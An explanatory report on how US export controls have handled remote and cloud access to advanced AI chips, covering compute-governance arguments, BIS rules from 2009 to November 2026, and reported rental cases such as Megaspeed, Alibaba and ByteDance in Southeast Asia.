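# Controlling remote and cloud access to AI training compute

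## Why does a chip's location say so little about who trains AI on it?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chips, in operations per second, or in the total number of arithmetic operations a job uses. For a training job, this total is called training compute and is measured in FLOP. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Most developers do not own that many, so they rent them from a compute provider, a company that owns or operates data-centre chips and lets others use them over a network. Remote access is the use of a chip by someone who does not hold it.

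The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, initially based on where the chips were shipped. A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in a third country without moving the chip or its own staff across a border. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, complained that "physical export controls" do not cover remote access and so let China reach US technology "through the cloud" (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, acknowledged in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that cloud computing has made it easier to use American computing power through data centres outside the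 restricted countries.

### Why governments regulate AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Developers build AI systems out of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects and therefore easier to govern in several ways.

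Large collections of AI chips are detectable. The H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, is still a common yardstick. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, so it needs a large building and a high-capacity grid connection. Compute is also excludable, because a chip running one customer's job cannot run another's at the same time, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few firms produce it. In early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

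None of this would help much if a developer could train a leading model on a few desktop machines, but training one takes far more computing power. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that peak out of each chip, which is plausible for a large job, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 H100s for a little over three months.

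Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that algorithmic progress keeps changing the relation between the two. They also note that small specialised models can be dangerous, that an owner could hide a data centre underground, and that a training run spread over many sites would be harder to spot than one in a single building.

The four properties describe chips, but a government usually wants to know about the user. When a chip's owner is also its user, finding the owner means finding the user. Renting separates the two and leaves the power to exclude users with the provider, who may have no reason to exercise it. Sastry and colleagues note that most AI development happens on rented chips, and that knowing where the big clusters are and who owns them "can only tell a regulator so much" about their use.

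### One rented training run, step by step

A developer in country A might sign a contract with a provider that is headquartered in country B and keeps its chips in a data centre in country C.

| Step | What crosses a border | What a customs officer can see | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider brings chips into C | Servers | A shipment, its buyer and its address | The hardware in full |
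| The developer signs up and pays | A contract and a bank transfer | Nothing | A customer name and billing details |
| The developer uploads data and code | Network traffic | Nothing | The volume of the traffic |
| The chips run the job for weeks or months | Commands and progress reports | Nothing | How many chips are running, for how long and how hard |
| The developer downloads the weights | A file | Nothing | A large outgoing transfer |

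Customs can inspect only the first step, which may happen years before the developer in country A has heard of the provider. Nobody has smuggled anything, and the paperwork can be entirely accurate, since the provider is the buyer and country C is the destination.

When training ends, the developer takes away the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make it work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in under half an hour. If the developer moved its data on hard drives instead, an officer could inspect them but would find ordinary storage devices. The chips stay in the same data centre, even if the next customer comes from somewhere else.

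The cloud provider sees much more than customs does. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from other jobs and to estimate how much compute it used. The provider would need access to the customer's own code and files to find out what data the model was trained on.

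A chip's location is poor evidence of whose model it is training, but it still determines which government can send inspectors to the building or order the operator to cut off a customer. It is also the natural evidence in a smuggling case, where the question is whether a chip has ended up somewhere it should not be.

### What the customer is renting

"Cloud" covers several arrangements, and they differ in how much control passes to the customer.

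The simplest kind of cloud service is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. The example above is IaaS. This arrangement worries export-control officials most, because the customer can do almost anything with the chips that an owner could, except physically remove them.

A customer can also lease a whole data centre, or a cluster reserved for it alone, often for years. Legally this may be the same kind of contract on a larger scale, but in practice the provider can come to resemble a landlord who supplies power, cooling and repairs to a single tenant. Whether the arrangement counts as remote access depends on who owns the chips. A tenant that buys the chips and only houses them in someone else's building is an ordinary purchaser, subject to ordinary chip controls. If the landlord buys them, the tenant has remote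 access.

With a managed training service, the customer uploads data and chooses settings, and the provider's software runs the job. The provider knows more about the job because it wrote the training program, and it can refuse particular kinds of job. Heim and colleagues count such platforms as compute provision only if they give the customer enough freedom over how to use the hardware.

Querying a finished model is a much thinner kind of access. The user sends a question to a chatbot, chips in some data centre compute the answer, and the user receives text. The user never decides which operations the chips perform and never receives the weights. Heim and colleagues leave this out of their definition of a compute provider. (The answers can serve as training data for another model, but that training happens on other chips, which someone must again own or rent.)

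### The vocabulary of US chip controls

US law regulates movements of controlled items. An export sends an item from the United States to another country, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a foreign country. The law also covers certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, so it applies to many chips that have never been in the United States, including some made in Taiwan.

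A licence is BIS's permission for one of these transactions. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of approval, some with a presumption of denial and others case by case, so a licence requirement can amount to anything from a delay to a near-ban. Many licence requirements depend on the item's destination, while end-use controls depend on what the item will be used for. An end-use control applies when the seller has "knowledge" of that use, which in US export law includes awareness that the use is highly probable.

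Two further terms define who counts as Chinese for these purposes. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It includes China, including Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026); the chip rules name Macau separately. The headquarters test assigns a company to the country where it, or its ultimate parent, has its head office, regardless of where it operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) added this test to its chip controls in October 2023. Some exporters doubted that the test still applied after BIS stopped enforcing a later rule that had absorbed it. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test had been in force throughout, as Wise, Leonard and Young (2026) report in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*.

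The controls also need a way of saying which chips are advanced. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The speed printed on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size of the numbers in the computation.

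NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the most powerful version of the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and a footnote in an NVIDIA (2024) datasheet gives the speed without it as half. TPP uses the lower, "dense" figure of about 989, which multiplied by 16 gives roughly 15,800. The 8-bit figure gives the same result, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. At 64 bits the H100 scores only about 4,300, but TPP is the highest of these results.

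The October 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800 TPP, and an H100 scores more than three times that. BIS adds the scores of a group of chips to get an aggregate TPP, which is about 15.8 million for a thousand H100s. However, TPP measures how fast chips can compute, while training compute is the total amount of computation, so a slower cluster can reach the same total by running for longer.

### Location, chip, workload, customer

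A rule on compute has to attach to something, and there are four main candidates.

Location is the oldest basis for controlling AI chips. The October 2022 controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, and since November 2026 most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence too. Customs services exist to enforce such rules, but the rules can keep a chip out of a country without stopping people there from using it remotely.

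A rule can be based on the chip's specifications, as the 4,800 TPP threshold is. This is useful because specifications are public and don't depend on anyone being honest about their plans. But a chip's TPP is the same whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory uses it, so BIS has used TPP to decide which chips need attention and other tests to decide which sales do.

Workload rules regulate what chips are used for. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, regardless of where the chips were or who had made them. Such a rule comes closest to targeting the activity that governments worry about, but it is also the hardest to check from outside, because someone has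 to establish what a rented cluster is being used for. Exemptions can also depend on the workload. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the November 2026 rule, restricts supplying chips to data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, but exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind that online shops use.

The headquarters test is a rule about the customer, so it can catch buyers that a rule based only on destination would miss. Under the October 2023 controls, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive H100s there, while a Singaporean-owned company did not. On the usual reading, though, the test applied only to whoever was to receive the chips, so it did not cover the subsidiary renting chips that the Singaporean-owned company kept.

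Closing that gap means asking the provider about its customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules serve this purpose by requiring the provider to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. A government can also make KYC a condition of exporting the chips. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China itself. According to the text filed with the Federal Register, one condition was that the recipient run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

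## How much AI training by restricted companies runs on rented chips?

Chinese developers rent a great deal of computing power outside China. Journalists have traced some of it to particular companies and buildings, and at least one contract covers enough to train a leading model. The share of all Chinese AI training that runs on rented chips is much harder to estimate, because the contracts are private and evidence that a company rented chips doesn't establish what it ran on them.

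### Rental, smuggling and the sale in between

A rented chip stays where it is, and US law mostly did not restrict rentals until November 2026. Smugglers move chips into China without the required licence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* distinguishes between the two, placing the vast data centres that some Chinese companies have built in Southeast Asia in a "legal gray area" and separately describing the illegal networks that, by experts' estimates, have moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

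Smuggling usually involves a lie about where the chips are going. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The Wire China describes one $55.6 million order from the court documents, for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The buyer falsely told the seller, Lenovo, that the chips were for an AI company in Thailand, and BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta.

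One way to look for smuggling is to check whether a buyer still has its chips. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that Nvidia asked the server makers Super Micro and Dell to do this with their customers in Southeast Asia. A provider would pass this check even if it rented all its chips to companies in Beijing.

Some frontier cases fit neither description neatly, because an exporter lawfully sells chips to a non-Chinese company that later rents them to a Chinese one. Many overseas rentals must start this way, since someone has to buy the chips first. But if the buyer's real head office is in China, the headquarters test applies and the exporter needed a licence for the original sale. If the buyer never meant to keep the chips, the sale was the first step of a smuggling operation.

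Alibaba rents chips in Southeast Asia and, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, is also one of several end customers for servers that a Thai company allegedly helped to smuggle. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) puts the value of those servers in the billions of dollars. Including them in a total for "overseas compute" would count chips that, if the allegation is true, are in China.

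### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the best-documented and most disputed provider. It began as an offshoot of a Chinese games company, took its current name in March 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). It is headquartered in Singapore and has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

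Reuters saw Megaspeed's internal records and published its findings on 1 December 2026. The records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest. Most of the hardware orders came from Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, and went to Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur.

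| Speedmatrix order from Aivres | Value | Implied number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,896 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,704 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 17,984 |
| 818 H200 servers | about $199 million | 6,544 |
| 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 17,928 |

The chip numbers are based on an assumed eight chips per H100 or H200 server and 72 per GB300 module, which is a full rack of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The prices, about $244,000 per server and $3.2 million per rack, are consistent with those assumptions. The five orders total roughly 70,000 chips.

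Two of them match rental agreements with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of servers in the larger H200 order. A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement covered 44,820 petaflops of capacity, due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop here is 10^15 operations per second.) That capacity exactly equals 249 GB300 racks at their 16-bit speed of 180 petaflops each. These matches strongly suggest that Megaspeed ordered both batches with Alibaba in mind.

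At 40% of peak speed, the GB300 batch alone could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 65 days.

In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded two refundable deposits from Apex, $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both under an agreement that runs until March 2028. The deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. Speedmatrix's own GB300 order cost $3.2 million a rack, or $3.8 million with extra components, so Alibaba's deposits were about as large as the price of the hardware. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix also pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. On paper Megaspeed owned the chips and Alibaba rented them, but if these deposits were paid in full, Alibaba put up most of the money and had a claim on the assets if the deal failed. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common between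 data-centre firms and their customers. That may well be true, and it would mean that in many other contracts, too, renting chips differs little from having someone else buy them for you.

The $13.3 billion includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it doesn't measure rented compute. About $300 million of it is cloud services that Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies sold to each other. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who ultimately used all of the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some of the exports may have needed. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters found no evidence in the documents that hardware reached China or that Chinese firms used it remotely.

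Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from the data firm Big Trade Data, cited by Crypto News Navigator. More than half were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited the company's data centres. About a year earlier, in late 2024, BIS inspectors found servers still sealed in their crates at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, according to a New York Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

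Crated servers might be destined for China, or they might be in storage until a building is ready, because data centres often take longer to finish than chips take to arrive. One of Megaspeed's data-centre agreements, with the Malaysian company YTL, covers 96 megawatts over seven years for $897 million, enough power for up to about 77,000 H100s. A business that only smuggled chips would have little use for that capacity, though a company could rent out some chips and smuggle others.

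Politico reported an allegation that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to funnel "hundreds of thousands" of advanced processors into China, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). That is more than all the chips in the customs records, including those Nvidia saw running. Either the customs records omit many imports or the alleged number is too high.

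Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion, according to Thairath Online, but it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Speedmatrix recorded its order for the 249 GB300 racks the next month. Nvidia's list would not necessarily have stopped the sale, because the seller was Aivres. Nvidia now says it is completing due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

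Megaspeed became front-page news in late 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation China calls a smear. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later, after President Trump intervened. The scandal helps explain why the US blacklisted Megaspeed when it did, but provides no evidence of how many chips restricted companies rent.

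On the day of his return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive US technology, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. The department did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips". That could be true even if Apex rented every chip that Megaspeed owned. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, which concerns how it got the chips, not who used them.

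Press accounts disagree on what Megaspeed is alleged to have done. A photo caption in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the company as suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Selling such access was legal for most of Megaspeed's history.

### ByteDance, Tencent, INF Tech and the hard drives

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. The report matters because it is specifically about training, while most of the other evidence is about capacity. It does not establish where either company trained any particular version of its main models, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao.

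The best clue to the scale of ByteDance's chip rental is the revenue of DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company with large sites in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance. But that revenue shows how much data-centre capacity the customer pays for, not how many advanced chips it rents. ByteDance could not lawfully have installed its own H100s there without a US licence. The machines may belong to another company that rents them to ByteDance, or they may be ordinary servers for TikTok's videos, or a mixture.

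DayOne also supplied Megaspeed. It cut ties with Speedmatrix after the blacklisting, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which owns WeChat, had secured access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips from Datasection, a small Japanese company with a site in Osaka. Tencent's contract ran through an intermediary, so Datasection's direct customer was not the company using the chips.

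INF Tech, a much smaller developer in Shanghai, is the clearest example of a lawful chip sale that ends with a Chinese company renting the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, which also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold 32 Blackwell racks, holding about 2,300 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million, and Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech to use. INF Tech said that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster of this size would need well over a year for a training run of 10^26 operations and about 50 days for one of 10^25.

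In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Their company was not named. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that they rented about 300 servers and that Malaysia's government was checking the story. If each server held eight chips, that is about 2,400 chips, too few for a frontier-scale project. The case is still good evidence of training, because answering chatbot queries would not require carrying that much data abroad.

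In August 2026, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the review to Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The link suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model on rented chips, but it doesn't establish which chips Moonshot used, where they were, or how much of the training ran on them.

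### From contracts to a share

Working out what share of Chinese AI training runs on rented chips abroad requires knowing how much capacity Chinese companies rent, how much of it is switched on, and how much of that is used for training. It also requires the same figures for the chips they use at home. These include Nvidia chips bought before the controls or under licence, Chinese-made chips from companies such as Huawei, and smuggled chips, whose number nobody outside the smuggling trade knows.

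Megaspeed shows how wide the error range is for even the first two of these. If all 136,000 imported GPUs were running and half were Blackwells, each equivalent to a little over two H100s for training, the fleet would equal more than 200,000 H100s. It would match about 1.3 million H20s, the weakened chip that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China, and could complete a 10^26 run roughly every two weeks.

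If the only chips running were instead 5,000 Blackwells, in line with the "few thousand" that Nvidia's staff saw, the same run would take about eight months. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 20, even though journalists and two governments have examined this provider and it appears in customs databases. The lower chip count is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out older chips and any site that Nvidia did not visit. The higher one assumes that no chips were in crates, warehouses or China. Neither accounts for chips used by non-Chinese customers.

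Adding the other cases to this would not give a reliable total. DayOne's revenue and Megaspeed's contracts may count the same chips twice, once as floor space and once as hardware, because Speedmatrix was a DayOne customer. The known cases could also easily miss a large part of the market, because newspapers report cases that look suspicious. A Chinese company that quietly rents from a large, well-known cloud provider, perhaps in the United States, is unlikely to appear in an investigation of shell companies.

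The weakest inference is that rented chips in use are being used for training. Alibaba sells cloud services to other companies, and ByteDance serves videos, recommendations and chatbots to hundreds of millions of users outside China. Southeast Asia would be a sensible place to run those services even without export controls. A GB300 rack can train a model one month and answer users' questions the next, and the lease, power bill and customs form would look the same. Documented cases show that restricted companies do train models on rented chips, but not whether training takes up most of the rented capacity or a small part of it.

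Markets offer rougher evidence. On 12 November 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity before a likely US rule could stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story rests on three unnamed people. Less than two weeks later, with the rule in force, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026). One would expect this if Chinese customers had been a large part of the region's demand. But AI shares were also falling sharply that month, and rental prices can drop simply because new chips have come onto the market.

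This evidence therefore doesn't support a claim that a tenth of Chinese AI training takes place abroad, or that half does. The providers could narrow the range, but before November 2026 they had little reason to share what they knew.

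## Why did US export law leave remote access alone, and what was tried before November 2026?

For almost eighteen years, BIS treated renting out computing power as a service outside export controls. It took that position in a January 2009 letter answering questions about what was then a new business. From 2023, it looked for ways to limit rentals without abandoning the position, mostly by attaching conditions to items that cross borders.

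### Nothing is shipped, so nothing is exported

The letter concerned providers that let customers store data or run programs on a large pool of networked machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Export controls apply to items that move. A customer who uses a distant machine never receives it, so there is no export to license. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

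The results of the computation do cross the border, and BIS had to decide who exports them. Under the regulations, an exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item, with the authority of a main beneficiary of the transaction. BIS decided that the customer is the beneficiary. But a customer abroad cannot be the exporter, because the exporter must be in the United States, and the provider is not the exporter either unless it acts as the customer's agent. Under this reasoning, there may be no exporter when a foreign developer trains a model on American machines and downloads it.

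Lawyers noticed the problem early. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic "a bit at odds" with normal export concepts. The law firm Nixon Peabody pointed out in *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) that BIS had made the user, not the provider, responsible for compliance. The US government will struggle to enforce compliance when the user is a company in Shanghai.

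The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). BIS said that no software is exported when foreign customers use an application on an American server without downloading it, even when the application is restricted encryption software and the user is a foreign government. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing the next month, thought this completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad without export authorisation.

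The argument is hard to fault as a reading of the word "export". When a foreign firm pays a Californian laboratory to test a sample, the laboratory's equipment is not exported. There is also a practical reason to treat remote access differently, because a provider can cut off a customer more easily than an exporter can recall a chip.

The argument is a weaker guide to the purpose of export controls. Governments restrict a machine because of what someone could do with it, and a developer can do most of those things with a rented one. Cutting off the developer's access afterwards doesn't undo the training, because the developer already has the weights.

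The facts have also changed since 2009. The enquirer told BIS then that the provider could not see which application a customer was running, and that nobody could tell which machine in the pool a user was on. BIS relied on those statements and warned that different facts might bring different obligations. A contract that reserves thousands of identified chips for one Chinese company is very different from the arrangement BIS considered.

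### What the opinions did not protect

A provider that sends a customer controlled software to make the service work is still exporting it. The same is true of technology, which in export law includes non-public manuals, instructions and consulting advice. An engineer who helps a foreign customer get a training job running could therefore need a licence, even though the rental itself does not.

The export regulations also restricted cloud services that assisted weapons work. Section 744.6 restricts what US persons do, including services that involve no controlled item. In 2009 it required a licence for any service that a US person knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed that this covered cloud computing if the provider knew about the use. Treasury sanctions applied separately.

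In the letter, BIS also addressed a rule that already restricted remote access. The rule let companies export some computers without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS accepted that this condition still applied to the computer even when its owner used it to provide an unregulated service. But it excused cloud providers when they could not tell which users were on which machine.

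In 2009, BIS could already control remote access by attaching a condition to hardware when it left the country. It chose not to apply the condition to the cloud because compliance looked impractical, but that reason is much weaker for a cluster reserved for one customer.

### The headquarters test and the AI Diffusion Rule

The headquarters test, which arrived with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), left the 2009 position intact, because it attached to the company receiving the chips and not to anyone renting them. (A Commerce Department proposal of January 2024 would have made US cloud providers identify their foreign customers.)

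BIS went much further in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. According to AGORA's archive copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS made exceptions for companies based in listed favoured countries and for small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year.

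Because the chips required an export licence worldwide, BIS could attach conditions on renting them out. Buyers using the exception for favoured countries had to sign a certificate promising not to rent the chips to companies from outside those countries for training the most advanced closed models, unless BIS gave permission.

The rule also made model weights a controlled item. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that this covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Models trained with less than a set amount of compute were exempt.

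To control model weights produced abroad, BIS adapted a rule from its controls on foreign chip factories. US law can cover a foreign-made product if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is a controlled item. BIS treated the data centre as the plant, the chips as its major component and the weights as its product. If a Chinese company had trained a large closed model on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, sending the weights to China would have required a US licence.

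This approach accepted that renting a chip is not an export and instead controlled the export of the trained model. It also dealt with the missing exporter by putting pressure on the provider. BIS keeps a list of "red flags", warning signs that should make a company ask questions before going ahead. The Diffusion Rule added one for providers that help train a controlled model for a company based outside the favoured countries. Such a provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer exported it without the required licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

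The red flag would have applied to a developer from any country not on the favoured list, not only China, even if the US had no particular dispute with that country. But a developer that published its weights would have been exempt from the weights control, which is a large exception because several leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so none of this was ever tested.

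### Military uses, and H200s for China

On the same day, BIS issued a statement about training. It presented the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, and described three situations that might require a licence:

- A company exports advanced chips to a provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, or in Macau.
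- A provider that already has the chips begins using them for such training, which BIS counts as an in-country transfer because the end use or end user has changed.
- A US person supports such training, through a contract or service for example.

BIS introduced the list with the condition that someone must also know that the model will serve a weapon of mass destruction or a military-intelligence use or user. Without that condition, the list would seem to cover nearly every large rental by a Chinese AI company. Alibaba training a general-purpose chatbot would not obviously meet the condition, and a provider in Johor would rarely have evidence either way. The statement interpreted existing rules and added no licence requirement for commercial training.

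BIS did change what it expected of providers and their suppliers. In 2009 a provider did not have to ask who its customer was. In 2025 BIS warned exporters not to "self-blind", meaning deliberately avoid finding out, and published a separate list of warning signs and checks. It also said it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if they had broken no US rule.

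The next attempt concerned chips going to China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Applicants had to show that the Chinese recipient would run the KYC checks described earlier. BIS also required a list of remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a commitment that the facility would limit how much computing it rented out for training and running models.

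This directly controlled remote access, but only to chips sold under these licences, and it was meant to keep out prohibited users, such as blacklisted companies. It could hardly have been aimed at Chinese companies in general, since they were the buyers.

This created strange incentives. If a Chinese company applied to buy H200s for a data centre in China, BIS reviewed the application case by case. If the company's subsidiary applied to buy the same chips for a data centre in Singapore, BIS applied a presumption of denial. But if a Singaporean company bought the chips and rented them to that subsidiary, the subsidiary needed no licence unless the use was military or weapons-related.

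### A rule in force that nobody enforced

BIS said in May 2025 that it would formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and replace it. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, though BIS officials had instructions to ignore it.

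In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined whether the press release announcing non-enforcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and gives Congress a period in which to reject it. The Commerce Department argued that the press release was only an early step towards rescission and a statement of how officials would use their discretion.

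GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the refusal to enforce was final, applied to everyone and suspended real obligations. The announcement was therefore a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, and the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

The finding changed little in practice because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). But it left companies in an awkward position, because on paper a provider training a large closed model for a foreign customer still had a red flag to consider.

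The same problem made exporters unsure about the headquarters test, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the test's licence requirement for the most advanced chips into a different section of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) settled those doubts in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, and confirmed in June that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips.

BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using chips. BIS did not define "bona fide". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets the reprieve as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence. The guidance closed off purchases by foreign subsidiaries more firmly but put no new limit on what they could rent.

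### Two bills in Congress

Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to regulate remote access directly. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers. A House committee approved the bill 51 to 0 in April 2025, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The 2018 Act lets the government regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, and certain activities of US persons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would add remote access by a foreign person to that list. BIS could then require licences for remote access, and the 2018 Act's penalties would apply to anyone who unlawfully gained or provided it. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed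 of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

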